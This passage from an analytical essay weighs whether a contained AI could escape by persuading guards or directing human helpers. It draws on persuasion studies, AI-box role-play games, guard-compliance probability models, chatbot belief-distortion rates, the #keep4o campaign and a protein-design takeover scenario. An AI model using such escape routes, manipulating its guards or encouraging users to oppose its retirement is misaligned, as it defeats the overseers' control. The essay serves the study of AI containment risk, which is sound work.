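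This fading can protect people against a campaign that makes its case in spring and needs them to remember it in the autumn, but not against someone who needs a guard to agree for only a minute to open a door. Persuaders can also come back, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations with an AI would maintain a change in opinion or increase it.

### Persuading people against their own interest

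In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that their prediction about persuasion covers only attempts to make people act against their own interest. They criticise an earlier set of tests in which people merely reported whether they believed a claim, or gave a £20 bonus to charity. They point out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

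The same criticism applies to nearly everything in the expert contest. Changing your mind about a British policy rarely leaves you worse off, and someone who gives 50p to Save the Children may be glad to have done it. So AI's wins there don't refute the prediction. But they weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for it, that human persuaders are already close to the limit, because trained humans were not close to it in ordinary text conversations about politics and charity.

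Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI won by typing faster. They say it is unclear how much their prediction should allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, and slow typing could be another. The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters fits their prediction well if it concerns persuasion at equal speed. But if the prediction concerns what AI can do in practice, speed is part of the ability, because an AI that wants to deceive somebody will not slow itself down.

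A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing decisions in which people have something to lose. It involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one option. In some conversations it was also told to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards that favoured one option.

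In the investment task, people who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy than people who had read the cards. In the health task, the AI did not significantly change how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. When it was not told to manipulate, it was also worse there than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. On policy, telling the AI to manipulate raised the share of its messages that used manipulative methods from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

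Even the investment task was not clearly against anyone's interest. Participants believed that their stake might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, the stake would grow by 17 per cent on average, so staking the bonus was reasonable. The study compared the AI with on-screen cards rather than trained people, so it does not show whether AI or trained people persuade better.

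*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a more relevant experiment from 2025, in which people who talked to an AI with hidden aims shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. The hidden aim alone worked nearly as well as explicit psychological tactics. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will be no better than a skilled human at pushing people towards bad choices, and testing that would require comparing it with con artists or high-pressure salespeople. Researchers cannot ethically ask either the AI or the human persuaders to do participants serious harm, so experiments will probably never test the cases that matter most.

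Self-interest may also protect people from persuasion less than it seems to, because a persuader can give them false beliefs about what is in their interest. People who send their savings to a fraudster, for example, usually think they are making a good investment. In the expert contest, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt that their partner had lied to them. False claims were also about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. A reader who cares only about their own money, but can't tell which claims about an investment are true, could still lose it to whoever makes the most claims.

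## One guard or many users: the most persuadable receiver

In their contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the effect of conversations over thousands of people. That average is useful to a political party, which needs many votes. But a fraudster needs only a few victims, and a boxed AI may need only one guard, so their success depends on how the most persuadable people respond.

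An average can hide the most persuadable people. Suppose a message moves one reader in a thousand from 0 to 100 on a scale of agreement and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift is 0.1 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment with 1,000 readers and 1,000 non-readers has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the researchers would almost certainly miss the effect.

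Now suppose that each person has a one in a thousand chance of complying with some request. If 5,000 people decide independently, the chance that they all refuse is

0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007,

so the chance that at least one complies is 99.3 per cent. With 1,000 people it would be 63 per cent, and with 100 people 9.5 per cent.

A sender can reach a large audience through a narrow channel, because a ten-word sentence contains the same number of bits whether one person reads it or 5,000 do. A sender who already knew which person in a thousand would comply could send the message to that person alone, since picking out that person takes only about ten bits.

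A sender with a single guard can't search for a more persuadable one, but it can ask again every day. Suppose guards give in to 1 per cent of first requests. If every guard has a 1 per cent chance of giving in on any given day, a guard who works 250 days a year has a 92 per cent chance of giving in at least once that year. But it could also be that one guard in a hundred gives in immediately and the other 99 never will, in which case asking again doesn't improve the sender's chances.

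### When several people must agree

Operators can change these odds by requiring more than one person's consent. The table gives the chance of release with three guards who decide independently:

| Each guard's chance of agreeing | Any one guard can release the AI | Two of the three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0003% | 0.0000001% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
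| 70% | 97% | 78% | 34% |

When guards rarely give in, requiring a second guard's approval makes release much less likely. If a sender could approach 5,000 separate pairs of guards and needed both members of a pair to agree, its chance of persuading at least one pair would be 0.5 per cent. A majority vote helps only if each guard is more likely to refuse than to agree. If each guard has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, a majority of three is more likely to release the AI than a single guard.

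Guards who work together may not decide independently. Suppose the AI needs to persuade only one member of each pair, who then persuades the other half the time. The chance of success with any one pair rises from one in a million to one in 2,000. With 5,000 pairs, the chance of success with at least one is 92 per cent.

People who talk to each other can also expose the sender. Suppose it approaches people one at a time, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of complying and a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and the first report ends the attempt. The chance that someone complies before anyone reports is then only 9 per cent (0.1 ÷ 1.1), however many people the sender could reach. A more skilful sender could improve those odds by being more persuasive or arousing less suspicion. Reports would come too late to stop a sender that contacts all 5,000 people at once.

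Even guards who reason perfectly would benefit from sharing their results. In the earlier example, a guard starts out 2 per cent sure that an AI is safe and needs to be 98 per cent sure. The AI can arrange a test that a safe system always passes and an unsafe one passes one time in 2,401, so a guard who sees a pass becomes 98 per cent sure. If 5,000 such guards each judge by a separate test alone, an unsafe AI has an 88 per cent chance of convincing at least one. But a convinced guard who checks with a single colleague will nearly always learn that the AI failed the colleague's test, which proves it is unsafe.

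### Playing the guard

In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing a game with people who said they could not imagine anything that would make them release a boxed AI. Yudkowsky played the AI and the other person played the guard, or gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the guard had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. The AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the guard knowingly and willingly lets the AI out. The guard may resist by any means, including bad logic and stepping out of character, but must keep talking. Afterwards neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

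Nathan Russell released the AI in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so in July. In an email that month, Yudkowsky wrote that McFadzean's game had taken about four hours. Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped. He writes, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

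Other people took up the game. A player who uses the name Tuxedage lost once as the AI, then beat a guard called SoundLogic in 2013 and lost two more games that year. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes a 2024 game against a housemate, Ra, who played the AI. The engineer had thought it impossible to lose, but released the AI after about four hours.

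| Player in the AI's part | Date | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | March 2002 | $10 to the guard for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky | July 2002 | $20 to the guard for refusing | Released |
| Yudkowsky (three games) | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars | Released once, refused twice |
| Tuxedage | 2013 | $20 to play, $40 more for a release | Released |
| Tuxedage (two games) | 2013 | In one, $300 to play or $750 for a release | Refused twice |
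| Ra | 2024 | None | Released |

In 2013 Tuxedage said that wins for the AI were the exception. But Justin Corwin reported that the AI was released in many of the 26 games he played, which had no time limit and were against people he had approached himself.

In the games, some people who were sure they would refuse did not, so a guard's confidence before the conversation doesn't guarantee refusal. A release also doesn't require a lasting change of mind. SoundLogic released Tuxedage but, when asked later, no longer stood by the decision.

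These games don't show how often a guard would give in, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His five opponents were volunteers with an unusual interest in AI. Even with a random sample, three releases in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Guards who win easily may also never report it, as two commenters on the 2024 account said of their own games. Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't rule out that some guards gave in to make people take AI risk more seriously, although one person did read the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that both players had followed the rules.

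Every guard also knew that no dangerous AI would escape, so the stakes were unlike those of a real release. In the table, guards released the AI in all four games with little or no money at stake, but in only one of the five with larger sums. That is too few games to be sure of a pattern, though it suggests that people refuse more often when they have a good reason to. One commenter compared the game to a prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and rarely talk their way out. The engineer replied that the real task would also be harder for the guard, who would face a far more capable opponent as a full-time job instead of a human for a few hours. Because a human played the AI, the results can't show the limit of what an AI could achieve through persuasion.

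The rules also allow only one guard, who may not consult anyone outside the game. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which all or a majority of a committee must agree, or in which guards can report secret conversations to one another, but he left it to others to try them.

### How often chatbots distort beliefs and decisions

Records of ordinary use can supply rates that the games can't. Most of the influence in these records is accidental, in that no person or system set out to produce that particular change, so deliberate influence needs separate evidence.

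Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations. They looked for cases in which Claude could have seriously distorted a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user. They then looked for signs that users had adopted such beliefs or acted against their own values.

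OpenAI published estimates of a different kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They cover the share of users who show certain signs of distress or attachment in a given week:

| What the company counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) |
| Signs of a distorted belief the user had adopted | Claude conversations | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
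| Signs of an action that went against the user's values | Claude conversations | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.07% (1 in 1,400) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.15% (1 in 670) |

At 100 million conversations a day, even the small share in the second row would come to 48,000 conversations daily. Some of the Claude users ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it.

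Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual distortion as lower bounds. They could see only one conversation at a time, and people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Their initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But the ratings also contain errors, and because these events are rare, even a few false alarms would inflate the count. The rates are per conversation, and a person may have hundreds of conversations a year. The share of people affected could therefore be higher, or a small group of troubled users could account for most cases.

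OpenAI's figures don't measure the chatbot's influence, because someone with psychosis may show signs of it in a conversation whatever the chatbot does. OpenAI also warns that for rare conditions even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Users seem to have chosen the direction of most of the distortion in the Claude study. Typically they asked Claude to confirm something they already suspected, Claude did, and they built on the answer. Claude seldom invented falsehoods outright. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a company that trains its models on users' approval could unintentionally encourage this behaviour.

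Susceptible people may also seek the most contact. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and MIT that surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a sender with many users would spend much of its time with people poorly able to resist it.

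### When the influence has an aim

Rates are much higher in experiments on aimed influence. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that AI could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories they had been uncertain about (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for assigned positions, some of them false. When the other person disagreed at first, the AI won them over 71 per cent of the time if it stuck to its position, but only 8 per cent if it conceded. In the last experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while human persuaders conceded in 39 of 614, often in their first message.

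The 71 per cent is not directly comparable with the one in 2,100 from everyday use. It covers only people who disagreed with the AI in an experiment, where they had little to lose by changing their minds. Everyday use includes a vast number of conversations about things like software, in which nobody's beliefs are being discussed.

Neither figure measures how often an AI could get someone to do a particular dangerous thing. The accidental rates could be too low, because nobody was trying to cause the distortions, or too high, because the distortions led in many directions. For example, someone's false belief that an ex-partner secretly loves them doesn't help a sender who needs a door opened.

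### Whether the persuadable people hold the keys

Sceptics reply that highly susceptible people rarely hold positions where they could do much damage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) similarly argues that very few people need to deal with a confined system directly, so its operators can screen and train them carefully.

Screening can keep the risk low when the group is small. If any of ten guards could release the AI, and each has a one in a thousand chance of complying, the risk is 1 per cent. Screening that cuts each guard's chance tenfold reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent. But if 5,000 employees can release the AI, the same screening still leaves a 39 per cent chance that at least one complies. Screening is also difficult if, as in the role-plays, people who are certain they would refuse turn out to be wrong.

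Sharma and colleagues note that members of the British House of Commons appear to use chatbots to help write speeches. If all 650 members were typical users and had one conversation each, the rate in the Claude study would imply a 27 per cent chance that at least one came away with a seriously distorted belief. But one member can seldom decide a vote, so a parliament has some of the protection of a large committee, which an official who can act alone lacks.

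People without such power can also put pressure on those who have it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from a protest hashtag, so these percentages don't show how common such bonds were among all users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also doubted whether the replacements were good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

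The campaign counts as accidental influence, because neither study presents it as something GPT-4o intended. But the same result would have helped an AI that wanted to stay in service. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

OpenAI ended the reprieve after six months, retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 even though users were again protesting, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT‑4o and older models* reports that 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. With some 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 800,000 people, many of whom may have had no strong feelings about it. So a company that has given way to a loud minority can still refuse it later.

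A persuaded majority would be harder to resist. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes a hypothetical AI that arrives in a message from another civilisation and runs in a sealed computer on the Moon. The paper discusses whether a democratic government could keep the AI confined there if most of its citizens wanted it released. The GPT-4o campaign doesn't test this, because perhaps one user in a thousand supported it.

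The sceptics' reply also assumes that a helper needs an important position. For some plans, an ordinary person with a free weekend and a credit card might be enough, depending on what a willing helper can physically do.

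## Advice that human hands must carry out

A helper who agrees to act still has to do the work. In the scenario from *AGI Ruin*, the helper only has to mix proteins that firms make to order. The hard part is the design, because the proteins have to assemble themselves into a working machine. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could get the design right, and he offers the plan as a lower bound on what such a mind could do.

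Yudkowsky had told a version of it fourteen years earlier in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans take the AI's role. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of 4,194,304 bits that takes about a month and a half to arrive. More patterns follow, the first few at ten-year intervals. From these the humans infer much of the physics of the senders' world, and conclude that their own universe is a simulation on one of the senders' computers. When the senders teach them to reply, the humans talk their way onto the senders' internet and read a few physics papers. They order the equivalent of proteins from laboratories, then pay an unsuspecting helper to mix the vials.

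Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame. He also argues that any limit on learning from evidence need not be close to what humans manage. A supernova's power is limited too, he notes, but a fireproof suit is no protection against it.

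The story's timings suggest another limit, because the humans have almost unlimited time to think but still have to wait for others to do physical work. The takeover lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, who therefore live about 60 billion times faster. The humans need a century to work out how the senders' proteins fold, but only a twentieth of a second passes for the senders. Winning the senders' trust and learning how their network works takes 35 minutes of the senders' time. Most of the rest of the three days presumably goes on laboratory work, postal deliveries and reading papers one bit at a time.

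### What thinking cannot replace

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a detailed reply to the claim about the apple. Two apples that fall side by side speed up equally and show no sign of pulling on each other. To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, that looks like evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract. The apples do attract each other, but if they are half a metre apart, the pull would move each of them only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, having forgotten to divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a pull between objects on Earth, Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

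Once twenty frames of video have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, further frames add almost nothing, though each contains as many raw bits as the first. Astronomers used telescopes to find some of the evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory, including an error of about a hundredth of a degree per century in the Newtonian prediction of Mercury's orbit.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence would *think of* relativity, and mathematicians did invent the necessary geometry before anyone had a use for it. titotal takes the claim to be that the superintelligence would have good reason to *believe* it. To build a machine that works on the first attempt, someone must know which theory is true, not just have a list that includes it.

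An AI with access to a library can look up the laws of physics, but it still has to work out what they imply. Physicists have had the equation for the electrons in a molecule since 1926. Each electron's likely position depends on the positions of all the others, so an exact description needs a separate number for every combination of positions. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and the ten electrons in a water molecule have 1,000^10, or 10^30, combinations. A small protein such as insulin has about 3,000 electrons, and its number of combinations has more than 9,000 digits. No ordinary computer, whoever designed it, could store that many numbers.

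Chemists use approximations instead. Nobody knows how good the best possible approximation is, so the size of the exact calculation doesn't prove that a useful answer is out of reach. *AGI Ruin* recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 now predicts the shapes of many proteins without solving the equation. But it learned to do so from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and nobody has a comparable set of measurements for nanofactories.

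The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that predicting what some systems will do takes as much computation as the systems themselves perform. If so, no intelligence could find a shortcut. Wolfram adds that such systems still contain pockets of predictable behaviour, and a designer can try to stay within those.

### How many experiments a plan needs

When calculation can't answer a question, somebody has to run an experiment, which is then limited by two of the factors Amodei lists, the speed of the outside world and the need for data. Experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to grow, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better with the same data.

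Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, each of which takes four weeks to run and two weeks to interpret, so the project lasts 120 weeks. An adviser who interprets every result instantly shortens it to 80 weeks, and thinking faster can't shorten it further. If the adviser also chooses experiments so well that five are enough, the project takes 20 weeks.

That saving is limited too, because an experiment that can only succeed or fail provides at most one bit. If one recipe in 1,024 works and all are equally likely, nobody can be sure of finding it with fewer than ten such experiments. If the adviser can first rule out all but eight recipes by reading, three experiments may be enough. A better instrument could also help, because a measurement with many possible results can provide several bits.

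Amodei thinks human researchers are far from choosing the best experiments. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year in tools and techniques, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He believes the rate could be at least ten times higher with many more talented researchers, because the same few people tend to make these discoveries, often late. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing method, but took another 25 years to see its wider use. Such examples benefit from hindsight, since nobody keeps a similar list of ideas that looked equally promising and failed. Still, they suggest that researchers could choose experiments much better.

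### Beginners in a real laboratory

A novice with an AI adviser might fail long before reaching the limits of chemistry. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave difficult practical tasks to 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

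The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters. Participants knew what they had to produce but got no instructions for producing it. They chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI beforehand.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the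 odds.

Other results were more favourable to the AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. On one task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the team added an analysis that combined the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62).

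Part of the trouble was the advice, because one task required exact specifications and the models often got them wrong. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right ones about as often as the other group. The medium was also part of the trouble. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. On the one task where the team could check, people who used the AI more did not do better.

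These models are now well over a year old, so the result is little evidence of what a current model could do, let alone a superintelligence. Hong and colleagues note that specialised models released since the trial make fewer errors of this kind, but better advice would not by itself improve anyone's manual skill.

### Patients and shopkeepers

Advice can also fail when following it takes no manual skill. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical situations written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three AI models. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

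When the models received the full description directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one (1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, but people who consulted them were no better at choosing than the control group.

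In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations on average. So of the 60 percentage points between the models and their users, about 26 were lost before the model made a good suggestion and about 34 afterwards. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left necessary facts out of their first message, and only seven of those added more later. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, of which about a third were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the good ones.

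The models caused some of the failures. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

When Bean and colleagues replaced the human users with AI models playing patients, the models got better results than real people did, and their results varied less. An AI that tested its advice on simulated helpers could therefore overestimate how well real people would follow it.

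All three models date from 2024. People with more training may also get much more out of such advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on diagnostic cases. Those with an AI model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without, and their odds of being right were 7.0 times as high (3.8 to 14.4). The two trials differ too much to compare directly, but medical students are better placed than most people to know which symptoms matter and to recognise a sensible answer.

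Business owners can take months to discover whether advice was any good. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. The others received standard business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

The adviser made no detectable difference on average. On an index of revenue and profit, its effect was 0.05 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.16). But it seems to have harmed the weaker businesses and perhaps helped the stronger ones:

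| Business before the trial | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | 8% lower |
| Above the median | 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | 15% higher |

The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, estimates the loss for weaker businesses at nearly 10 per cent. Even in the most conservative of the original checks, the gap between the two groups was 0.23 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.42).

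Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in 4,810 messages to the adviser. Owners of strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and received similar answers, about two dozen suggestions each, but they used different suggestions. Owners of weak businesses were 11.8 percentage points more likely than similar owners without the adviser to mention discounts or advertising, which cost money and may not bring in customers. Owners of strong businesses more often made changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise of their own to benefit from AI advice, and that human coaches may help supply it.

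These people had volunteered and had little distrust to overcome. Many of them acted on the advice they read, but it did most of them little measurable good.

### Which failures a better adviser could prevent

A plan that depends on a helper can fail at any of five points:

| Point of failure | What happened in the trials | What a more capable adviser could do |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Over half of the sampled medical users first left out facts that mattered | Ask for the missing facts |
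| The advice | Models often gave wrong laboratory specifications | Make fewer errors, except where the answer needs a new experiment |
| The understanding | Users passed over correct diagnoses, and weaker businesses chose generic advice | Recommend one action and explain it clearly |
| The skill | Very few laboratory novices finished the core tasks | Coach the helper, find an easier method or hire an expert |
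| The equipment | The researchers supplied a full laboratory | Get someone to buy it, or plan around what is missing |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helper describes the problem properly 70 per cent of the time, the advice is right 95 per cent of the time, and the helper understands it 50 per cent of the time. The helper then has a 40 per cent chance of carrying it out correctly and a 90 per cent chance of having the right equipment. If these chances are independent, the plan works about 12 per cent of the time. Making the advice perfect raises that to only 12.6 per cent. If the adviser's questions also always get a proper description of the problem, and the helper always understands the advice, the figure rises to 36 per cent. It can't go higher unless somebody improves the helper's skill or equipment.

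Medical chatbots in 2024 were roughly in this position, because their medical knowledge was already good but users couldn't get at it. A system that understood people better might therefore do much better without any more medical knowledge. In the laboratory trial, the advice could also have been much better.

People who lack a skill tend to fail in the same way each time, so three attempts would probably not raise the 36 per cent success rate to 74 per cent, as they would if failures were a matter of luck. Hong and colleagues set no limit on attempts, and most of their participants still did not succeed in the weeks they had.

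Many of the remedies in the table also need more communication than a narrow channel allows. The adviser needs at least one more exchange to ask for missing facts, and it probably needs to watch someone work to correct their technique. A system limited to one short answer a day could do little of either, however well it understood the problem. It would have to find an action simple enough for the helper to get right from a few words.

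Yudkowsky's scenario avoids many of these difficulties because professional firms do the skilled work, with their own equipment and trained staff. The laboratory trial is weak evidence against it because Hong and colleagues tested whether AI can make beginners competent, while the scenario requires an AI to design something entirely new that works almost immediately. A better test would have an AI design a harmless device unlike any existing one, order the parts from professionals and see how many attempts it takes. If it takes dozens, the plan needs months of orders and deliveries, and somebody may ask what the orders are for in that time.

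### When no hands are needed

Amodei expects powerful AI to control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. That would remove errors caused by the helper's misunderstandings and unsteady hands, but the cells would grow no faster.

Software also removes most of the waiting. A computer runs a correct program whether or not its owner understands it, and can often report a mistake within seconds, so the sender can correct it and try again thousands of times a day. A script of 500 characters carries at most 3,500 bits, no more than the restricted AI's words in a typical conversation in the persuasion contest. Those words moved one person's opinion by about ten points. The script could delete a company's records or transfer its money, if the computer that runs it has permission to do so or has a flaw that lets the script exceed its permissions.

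In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. The agents could run commands themselves, so they didn't need to teach a person how to do it. To restore the human bottleneck, an operator has to have a person run the commands. That person must be able to understand each command before running it, because someone who pastes in whatever the AI writes adds only a short delay.

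## Chess with missing pieces: skill against a shortage of means

Skill can partly make up for a shortage of means, which are the helpers, equipment and permissions a system has. Odds chess offers a way to measure how much. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, as when a parent removes their own queen before playing a child. The missing pieces reduce the effect the player's moves can have, but they narrow the player's channel only a little, since a choice among 30 legal moves still carries about five bits.

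titotal, the blogger who disputed how much a mind could learn from a falling apple, tried odds games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, or engines. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing at the level of a casual online player and losing only one game in ten when Stockfish had no queen. When it lacked both bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it lacked a rook, the first win took about 50 attempts, and a missing knight was no help at all. In an even game, titotal's estimated chance of winning was 1 in 1.3 million.

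### What a rating gap predicts

That estimate comes from the Elo system, which gives each player a number based on past results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A rating lead of 200 points predicts a score of 0.76 per game, and a lead of 400 predicts 0.91. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish's rating as 3,700 and Magnus Carlsen's peak, the human record, as 2,882. That 818-point gap predicts a score of 0.991 for Stockfish, so Carlsen at his peak could expect less than one point from 100 even games.

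The formula can also convert a score into a rating. Someone who scores 75 per cent against players rated 2,000 on average has performed like a player rated 2,191. In odds chess, this performance rating measures how strong a player remains after giving up a piece.

Sceptics about superintelligence have used such numbers to argue that means soon outweigh skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses a rating of about 3,500 for the engine AlphaZero and a value of about 200 Elo points for each pawn. By these figures, losing a queen should reduce AlphaZero to about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush it. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can win, and that some imbalance of resources will always be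 too much for any intelligence.

But titotal played against an engine not designed to play with missing pieces, and the forecast about AlphaZero had the same weakness.

### The Leela odds bots

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Since 2024 its developers have run versions for odds chess on Lichess, a free chess website, where they had played more than a million games by December 2025. Leela usually answers within a second or two, so the clock mainly limits the human. The table gives some of the results:

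| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's points – opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 3 – 7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 – 4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 – 0.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 – 4.5 |
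| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 – 14.5 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 – 9 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 – 20 |
| Queen | Players with Lichess ratings over 3,000 in one-minute games, to January 2025 | 1 minute | 363 – 83 |

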